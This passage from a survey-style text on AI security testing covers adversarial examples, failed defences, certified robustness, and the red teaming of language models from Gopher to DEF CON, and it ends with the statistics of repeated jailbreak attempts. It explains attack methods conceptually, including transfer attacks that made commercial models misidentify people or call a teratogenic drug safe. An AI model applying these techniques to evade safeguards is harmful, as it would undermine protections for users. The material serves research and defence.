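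To find d, the attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the network's error, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows which way to move each colour value, then changes the picture and repeats the process, often hundreds of times, while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. In many later studies, each colour value could change by at most about 8 of its 256 possible levels.

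Some changes designed to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures. In the digit experiments, the rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair of networks. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker who cannot inspect a network may be able to practise on a substitute, much as Karger and Schell rehearsed on the Multics at Rome.

### Why there is no line to correct

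When Karger and Schell found that the Multics supervisor looked up an address twice, Honeywell could correct the routine. A network that mislabels a panda as an ostrich has no faulty routine to correct, because its program does the arithmetic correctly. The mistake comes from the parameters, which are set during training and work together on every picture.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation for adversarial examples. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the right label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Many of these patterns are real but fragile, so a small change to the picture can reverse them.

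The researchers tested this with a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network would, for example, classify a dog as a cat, and then labelled that picture "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that really do help to identify cats. In another experiment, the researchers removed most of the fragile patterns from the training pictures, and ordinary training then produced a network that was much harder to fool.

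These experiments establish one cause of adversarial examples, but there are others. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples that did not use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular network's parameters. Even so, a programmer cannot find and correct such a bug in the code.

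*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial examples as unpatchable, whereas developers can often fix ordinary software flaws with a small change to the code. It notes that conventional computing also has a few unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Engineers manage these by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of protection.

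### Thirty-two defences

Researchers proposed many defences after 2013, usually with evidence that known attacks failed against them. Three later studies attacked the defences again.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting altered images. Five methods made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, trained to put altered images in a separate class, caught 98.5 percent of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When they targeted both the detector and the classifier, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger on average.

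Carlini and Wagner's hardest case was a detector that ran a picture through randomly altered copies of the network and checked whether the answers agreed. The detector still caught 60 percent of the altered pictures from the first attack they designed for it. They worked out that their search had used a poor measure of progress, replaced it, and got through 98 percent of the time. The new attack needed noticeably larger changes to the pictures than before, and they considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

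Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes unintentionally, but pictures that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The designers of one defence, which resized pictures at random, had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The new attack reduced that network's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

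The other two defences performed as their designers claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. The better one still classified 47 percent of small colour photographs correctly under attack, whereas an ordinary network gets about 95 percent of unaltered ones right. This was progress, but an attacker could still fool the network more than half the time, so it was not secure in any usual sense. Adding another defence to adversarial training could also lower accuracy under attack. One combination had a claimed accuracy of 80 percent, but Athalye and colleagues cut it to 30 percent, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

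By 2020, designers had learned to test against attackers who knew about the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its designers had reported.

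| Study | Defences attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | All evaded, though one only with much larger changes |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 broken completely, 1 partly; 2 matched their claims |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | All 13 weaker than claimed |

Altogether, 30 of the 32 defences failed at least partly. The researchers did not choose the defences at random, so this is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But all 13 defences in the 2020 study had passed expert review at major conferences. The designers of 12 agreed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

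### The adaptive-attack standard

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker designs it after the defence is complete and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, they need a new attack to test it.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this into a standard for the field, with a checklist. They call robustness a "negative goal" and apply Schneier's rule to machine learning, writing that people can believe in a defence only after adaptive attacks on it have failed. They also adopt Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a secret its owner can easily replace, such as a key.

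Under the checklist, designers are meant to finish their defence, then switch sides and try as hard as they can to break it. The 2020 results show that this arrangement is weak because, as Schneier had said of ciphers, people are bad at breaking their own work. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than those the designers had tried. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

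The standard is also narrow. Most of these studies allow only small changes to a picture, while a real attacker could put a sticker on a road sign or use a different picture altogether. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it is exact enough to test and because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

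### Certified robustness

Some researchers tried to escape the cycle by proving that a classifier would withstand attack. Exact methods could check every permitted change to a picture, but only for fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size without analysing its internal workings. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues improved the guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the strongest guarantee that the method can give without further knowledge of the network.

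The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs them all through the network. The most common label wins. A small change d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label has a large enough lead, no small change can overturn it. When the winner gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the label cannot change as long as d is shorter than

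R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 0.5. The length of d here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

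| Guaranteed for changes up to | Correct, with the guarantee | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A well-known ordinary network of the period classified 78 percent of pictures correctly, so even the weakest guarantee reduced accuracy on normal pictures somewhat. Adding more noise widens the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

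The guarantees cover only very small changes. A change of length 1.0 can turn one value from black to full brightness, or move a thousand values by 8 levels each. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical ImageNet picture, moves each by only a third of a level. An attacker allowed to move every value by 8 levels could make a change about 24 times as long.

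Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Because the method estimates p from a sample, each guarantee also had up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so if the network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the method may certify the wrong label.

Unlike the developers of seL4, Cohen and colleagues had no specification to work from, because nobody can define exactly what a panda looks like. They instead proved a result about distances between pictures. The result does not cover rotating a picture or adding a sticker to it.

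### The position in 2025 and 2026

The methods of 2019 and 2020 are still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows the 2019 checklist and measures robustness with AutoAttack, a 2020 suite of four standard attacks that automatically checks whether each has run long enough. AutoAttack makes results comparable and helps expose careless claims. But it was not designed for later defences, so passing it is only a minimum requirement. In 2025, researchers also applied the adaptive-attack standard to defences for language models.

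The weakness remains, and Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more than a decade of study had brought little progress on robustness. For much of that time it was reasonable to ask whether the weakness mattered outside laboratories, since a criminal can usually fool a classifier by simpler methods. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that it matters now because people ask AI models to check pictures.

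Researchers tested six commercial models that read images, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Without access to the models' parameters, they prepared altered pictures on publicly available networks and relied on transfer, a method from 2016. They made hundreds of attempts to get a model to mistake one person for another or accept a picture it should have blocked, and succeeded 22 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the task. In a separate demonstration, a model's response to a user described a drug known to cause birth defects as generally safe to take during pregnancy.

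Zhang and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because a determined attacker could try several versions of a picture before using one. Refusal training does not help against this kind of attack, because the model's error is in interpreting the picture, not in deciding whether to answer.

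## Red teaming reaches language models, 2020 to 2023

Researchers who attacked image classifiers could easily tell when they had succeeded, because a picture of a panda has a correct label. A chatbot can answer a question in many acceptable ways, so someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. In the early 2020s, AI developers came to call the search for harmful replies red teaming. A red team in computer security imitated an attacker with a definite goal, but by 2023 the term in AI often meant any organised attempt to make a model produce something its developer did not want.

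### A way to check developers' claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways of checking whether they followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made ten recommendations for making such checks possible. Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the other contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies. They wanted developers to make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy that others could test against evidence. They did not expect certainty, because methods for proving anything about machine learning were still at an early stage.

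One recommendation was that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods. The definition, taken directly from security, described a red team as a group that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system" and tries to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods". The reasoning was close to Schneier's. People who build a system often fail to foresee how it could cause harm, and others may find it easier to think like an attacker.

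In a 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues said a red team could make a company's safety claims more believable, but only if the company could show that the team used effective methods. Few AI developers then had staff who knew much about threat models or attacks on machine learning. The report therefore suggested a professional community of red teamers from many companies, which would spread the cost and notice attacks that worked on several systems. It also warned that such a community might settle on one way of working and create a false sense of security. A study of image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues published the same year supports this worry, since no single attack worked in every case.

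### One language model questions another

Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the one that users found. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that people writing test questions by hand would keep missing failures because they could write so few. They used a language model to generate questions in bulk.

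The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the questions. A smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

Perez and colleagues generated questions in four ways:

1. They gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and had it continue the list.
2. They added five of the resulting questions to the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(10r), so a question whose reply scored 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.
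3. They trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. They continued from there with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), which climbs steeply as r approaches 1. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discouraged it from repeating a single successful question.

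The first method produced 500,000 different questions, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7 percent) as offensive. The next two methods raised the rate, and reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty took it above 40 percent. But 78 percent of the questions from that last version contained the word "invisible", because training had led the question generator to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. Fixing that one weakness might have eliminated most of the successful attacks, so the attack success rate is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the chatbot had.

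With a stronger penalty, the generated questions were about as varied and effective as questions that paid people had written for an earlier study, but they exposed different failures. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of those from the first method. The human questions mostly showed how the chatbot responded to provocation, while the generated ones more often showed what it might say to a polite user. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human study.

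All these figures depend on the classifier that judged the replies. Perez and colleagues had trained it on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, and they warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. Flagging harmless replies wastes people's time, but missing harmful ones is worse because nobody will look at them. A classifier trained to detect insults will also miss false medical advice.

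The researchers used a simpler check for some other harms. They searched the replies for runs of 13 words that also appeared in Gopher's training data and found 1,709 replies with copied text. In 821 of them, the copied passage appeared only once in the training data, so the chatbot could reveal even rare private material. They also generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real numbers in the wrong context, such as a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

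Perez and colleagues also asked the model for home addresses. Only one reply in 100,000 seemed to contain an address, and it looked invented, so they concluded that the risk was low. By the 3/n rule, zero real addresses in 100,000 replies puts the rate below about 0.003 percent, provided that the search recognised every address. But this bound applies only to questions like the ones they generated, and an attacker looking for a particular person would ask something else. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a lack of failures is evidence only about the kinds of question tested.

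They thought a company's own red team still had some advantages over outside attackers. It can send as many questions as the company's computers can handle, compare replies with private training data, and start before the product goes on sale.

### Paid workers attack twelve models

Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger experiment with human attackers. The AI developer Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States through two websites for casual online work and asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly". They made 38,961 attacks on 12 models, which covered four designs at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The researchers assigned the models at random and did not tell the workers which one they faced.

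At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the choices between replies to train another model to score replies for harmlessness. Two of the four designs used that scoring model.

| Design | How it worked | Attacks | Harder to attack with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation made the model act as an assistant | 5,152 | No |
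| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | No |
| Rejection sampling | The model produced 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two with the best harmlessness scores | 3,981 | No, but hardest overall |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewarded the model for replies that scored well | 7,871 | Yes by harmlessness score, no by workers' ratings |

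The best-known result is that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because it rests on the harmlessness score that those models had been trained to maximise. Each larger model had also been trained with a larger scoring model, so better scoring may explain some of the improvement. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any design.

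The result for the prompted models is more convincing, because both measures agree. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of inputs, the sample conversations had seemed to make models much less toxic. But the prompted models did no better than the plain ones against people who could change their approach after each reply. Designers of image classifiers had already seen adaptive attacks break defences that had passed fixed tests.

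Rejection sampling gave the best protection at most model sizes, but Ganguli and colleagues thought it did so largely by making the assistant evasive. An assistant that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so a low attack success rate should be read alongside a measure of helpfulness.

#### Whether reviewers agreed

Workers reported success in about 35 percent of attacks. To see whether other people would agree, the researchers had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

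κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of pairs of raters who agree and Pₑ is the share who would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.32 when the researchers counted the original attacker as a fourth rater. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they then left out the attacker. If half of all attacks succeeded, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two raters agreed about three times in four. Some disagreement was inevitable because the researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. But with this much disagreement, two companies could report very different success rates for the same model because they hired different judges. A developer who disliked a red team's findings could also blame the judges, as Pentagon officials could blame the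 umpires of a war game.

#### What the workers missed

About 50 people made 80 percent of the nearly 39,000 attacks. Anthropic paid most of the workers by the task, and some reused one template, changing only the group to insult and the first letter of the insult. The researchers did not know whether the workers had any specialist knowledge. Some workers asked the models for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and only someone who knows about weapons or chemistry can judge how harmful the answers were. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code.

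Informal tests by Anthropic's own staff gave the clearest sign of a gap in the published collection of attacks. The model trained with reinforcement learning would produce offensive text when staff asked it to play a malevolent character, but the collection contains no successful attacks of this type. The staff had made far fewer attempts than the collection's contributors, but they knew the model better.

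Anthropic released the whole collection, which had cost at least $60,000 in worker pay alone. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that someone could use it to train a more harmful model, but judged that the benefit to other researchers outweighed that risk. They also wrote that companies have strong reasons to keep such findings private, because publishing them can be embarrassing.

### Outside experts test DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

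In February 2022, before releasing its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Ganguli and colleagues describe them as specialists chosen for their fields. The researchers examined subjects including bias, harassment, disinformation, and copyright and trademarks. Anthropic's study did not cover copyright or trademarks.

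One of the group's main suggestions was to let only trusted users try DALL-E 2 at first. OpenAI followed it and limited access to about 400 people, who could not use the pictures commercially. This was a change of policy, since the company had let selected businesses use its earlier text generator, GPT-3, commercially while scholars were still studying its biases.

Red teaming did not remove DALL-E 2's biases. OpenAI had tried filtering sexual images out of the training data, and found that the model then produced fewer pictures of women. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later change to how the system handled requests, such as "firefighter", that did not specify race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI linked its safety improvements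 in this period to what it had learned from the limited release, so the red team may have helped most by giving OpenAI time for a second test with more people.

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists their fields, which included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished its initial training. They tested an early version with few safeguards, then later versions as OpenAI added more. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, separately examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

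The experts' findings led to further research and testing in the riskiest areas. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on committing crimes, and added classifiers to help the company detect misuse. OpenAI wrote that the released version was significantly safer than the early one but many risks remained. It also listed removing some sexual material from the original training data among its safety measures, but this is very unlikely to have been a response to the experts' findings, because they began work only after that training had ended.

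The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 testers by name and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans. The names help readers judge the testers' skill, which partly determines how strongly a failed attack suggests that the model is safe. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers had probably shaped the results. Most had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they were likely to look for dangers that already worried people like them. OpenAI also said that it had picked the published examples to illustrate particular harms, so they show what the model could do but not how often it did so.

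### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, anyone attending DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could red-team language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. SeedAI, the AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming event with White House support. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, reports 2,244 participants.

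Each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks appeared on a *Jeopardy!*-style board. The broadcaster KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for making a model produce false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for making it show bias against a group of people. Other tasks included getting a model to give a wrong answer to a sum and extracting a fake credit card number. Participants exchanged about 165,000 messages with the models, an average of about 74 each.

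When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives these results from the organisers' later report:

| Task | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geographical information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |

These percentages differ from the usual attack success rates because participants could choose which conversations to submit. Someone who failed 20 times and then got a wrong sum could submit only the last conversation, so the 76 percent mainly reflects how well participants recognised a success. ITPro Today reported 2,702 submissions, which works out at roughly 60 messages per submission. To measure how often attempts succeed, the organisers would have had to count abandoned attempts too.

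The organisers found that participants had trouble making the chatbots break their own rules but could easily get them to produce false information. The chatbots were also bad at protecting secrets. This pattern is plausible, because developers train models to refuse forbidden requests, and a user can get a wrong sum without making one. The finding that the rules were hard to break needs more caution, because fifty minutes is a very short time to attack an unfamiliar model. The Orange Book had required evaluators to spend at least 20 hours at the machine, even for its lowest classes. The news site CyberScoop reached a less reassuring conclusion, that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

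Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, argued that public exercises bring in more varied people than a professional red team does. She thought they therefore complemented the testing that a US executive order required of companies from October 2023. People with different backgrounds phrase questions differently, and Anthropic's experience with its 50 busiest workers suggests that a larger crowd alone is not enough. But *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers did not consider public red teaming a substitute for other measures. The exercise had covered only text, and models that produced pictures, sound and video could cause harm in other ways.

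### How the meaning changed

Participants at DEF CON could coax a wrong sum out of a chatbot without imitating any particular enemy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out after the event that security red teams try to get into a system as a real attacker would, whereas AI red teaming had come to mean mostly typing prompts. Some experts thought AI red teaming was closer to stress testing, in which engineers push a product to its limits to see where it fails.

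The definition of red teaming changed along with the practice. Brundage and colleagues' 2020 definition centred on the attacker. Two years later, Ganguli and colleagues defined red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, used the term for any method that adversarially probes a system. It adopted a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that covers harmful abilities and outputs as well as threats to a company's infrastructure, and does not require testers to specify an attacker.

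OpenAI noticed early that the term "red team" did not fit much of its testing. It quoted the 2020 definition in the GPT-4 document, but acknowledged in a footnote that much of the testing looked for unusual failures rather than imitating attacks. The company said it was working on clearer terms to avoid "false assurances", and kept "red team" for the time being because its testers were used to it.

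The broader meaning is useful because a chatbot can do serious harm with no attacker involved. It might give a distressed person the wrong helpline number, for example, and a team that only imitated criminals might never look for that. But when a company announces that its model has passed red teaming, customers no longer know what kind of attacker, if any, the testers had in mind. The testers may have checked thousands of rude questions and never considered whether someone could steal the model or tamper with its training data. CSET noted that the teams at Google and NVIDIA did examine such threats, so the term covered very different amounts of work at different companies.

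### What replaced the early methods

Developers now combine people with automated attackers. OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers for its 2024 model GPT-4o and reports that they spoke 45 languages, which partly answers the complaint that GPT-4's experts were mostly Western. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still treats specialists as a way to discover risks that a company has not thought of. DEF CON's organisers also changed their exercise. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants in 2024 had to find flaws missing from the developer's published description of a model. This was much closer to what Brundage and colleagues had proposed, because it tested a specific claim.

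Automated methods have changed the most since 2022. Researchers first addressed the attacking model's tendency to repeat one trick, as in the questions about being invisible. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards the attacking model for trying unfamiliar questions, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims for attacks that are both varied and successful. Perez and colleagues had also suggested training the attacker and its target together, so that each round of attacks would lead to repairs. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies a similar idea, called self-play, at large scale.

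The success rates from 2022 are now only of historical interest, because the Gopher chatbot had no refusal training and relied on written instructions to behave well. The warning about automated judges still applies. In the curiosity-driven study, no human participant got a reply that the judge rated more likely toxic than not, while the automated attacker got many. But one of those replies politely explained that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the judge rated it 98.7 percent likely to be toxic. Some of the machine's lead over people may therefore have come from finding mistakes in the judge. Human judges have not resolved the problem either. Anthropic's reviewers disagreed about a quarter or more of the time, and four years later researchers were still examining the problem in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

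## Why the argument applies to models trained on vast data

Schneier developed his argument about failed attacks for ciphers, which are short and exactly specified. A language model is neither, and its developers wrote the training program but not the resulting behaviour. Three steps of the argument apply at least as well to models: ordinary use reveals little about security, designers are poor judges of their own work, and capable outsiders may find what the designers missed. The last step, that confidence should grow as skilled attackers keep failing, applies less strongly because a failed attack on a model rules out less than a failed attack on a cipher.

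### No exact rule to break

An attacker can prove that a cipher is broken by showing the decrypted message. The rule "give no harmful help" is much vaguer, so a successful attack on a model is harder to identify. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from the observation that good and bad information have no universal definition, so every organisation that runs a model must set its own policy. Even a detailed policy leaves hard cases. For example, a request to show how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief.

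Facts outside the conversation can also change the answer. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The help seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding. In another example, a model that must not attack software notices an unknown flaw in a cryptographic library and writes a secure program that avoids the affected function. The odd workaround could show a careful reader where the flaw is.

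Großmann concludes that alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people intend, is not well defined. But he accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an AI agent to approved actions, and a red team can test those precisely. To test the broad rule against "harmful" behavior, testers have to choose example requests and a judge, and the result depends on both choices. Nobody can specify "harmful" as exactly as seL4's developers specified their kernel, so evidence about that rule has to come mainly from tests.

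### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Karger and Schell could read the source code of Multics, but a language model's developers have no equivalent to read. They shape its behaviour largely through examples and ratings, and Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why this cannot guarantee safety. A reward model learns from people's rankings of sample replies, then scores replies no person has ranked. People rank inconsistently, the reward model may generalise wrongly from their rankings, and no set of examples covers every harmful ability a model could have learned from its training data.

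A model's developers may not know what it can do, whereas a cipher's designers at least know every step of the cipher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools. A model that fails a chemistry task when a tester asks directly may manage it with a better prompt or a search tool. So when a red team cannot get a model to show an ability, the model may lack it, or the team may not have found the right way to ask. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders with different knowledge, but also a reason to treat their failure to find an ability as weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

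### The number of possible prompts

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, has 100,000 possibilities in each position, so the number of different prompts is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

A billion computers that each tried a billion prompts a second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10³⁵ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Most of those prompts are nonsense, but if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁵⁰ sensible ones. Nonsense can also be dangerous. Spelda and Stritecky describe an automated search for strings of characters that an attacker can add to a forbidden request to stop several different models from refusing it. Recent models also accept prompts far longer than 20 tokens. Vassilev compares the longest to a full library shelf of text.

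Large programs pose a similar difficulty. Spelda and Stritecky borrow the term "path-complexity catastrophe" from software testing, where it describes how quickly the number of routes through even a simple program grows. But programmers write down where those routes divide, so a tester can often group inputs that the program treats alike and try one from each group. Nobody knows how to group prompts this way. A model may refuse one request and fully answer another that means the same thing to a person.

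### What random output changes

A wrong key for a cipher stays wrong however often an attacker tries it. A refused prompt may work on the next try, because the software around a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

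With p at 1 percent, 100 tries give the attacker a 63 percent chance.

| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Random output also makes successes harder to interpret. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if it works on all k tries. If the tries are independent and each works with probability p, the chance of that is pᵏ. An attack that works half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3 percent chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters for someone who needs a single harmful answer, and the second for someone who needs the attack to work every time.

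#### How success grows across many requests

The formula applies to one prompt, but testers usually report an average over a set of harmful requests, and that average grows more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from repeated attacks with 159 requests and found that some requests succeed quickly, while a few keep failing over a great many attempts and lower the average.

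Suppose half the requests have a 10 percent chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1 percent chance. The average chance is about 5 percent, for which the formula predicts 99 percent success after 100 tries. The true figure is 55 percent, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by then but only a tenth of the hard ones have.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average success rate S(k) often follows a power law:

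−log S(k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the kind of attack. They proved that this pattern appears when the distribution of success chances has a particular shape near zero, with enough very hard requests to slow the average. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the pattern. Attackers got a harmful reply to every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests left.

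Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same idea to predict the result of 1,000 tries from 100. The obvious method is to measure each request's success rate and put it into the formula for repeated tries. This underestimates the danger, since a request that fails 100 times gets a measured rate of zero, and the formula then predicts that it will fail for ever. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimated its shape from all the requests together. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n tries, their forecast for N tries is

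S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

where a smaller α means more very hard requests. If 60 percent succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, for example, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80 percent.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, while the obvious method's were off by 12. In one case the true figure was 93 percent, the obvious method estimated 77 and the new one 89. One attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a comparison based on single tries can mislead anyone facing an attacker who can keep trying.

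In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In tests on five small open models, with up to 10,000 variations of each request, the exponent changed as the number of tries grew. According to Biroli, the share of requests that still fail eventually shrinks faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a defender who relied on that prediction would be too optimistic. Both methods assume that the attacker varies requests at random. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries.

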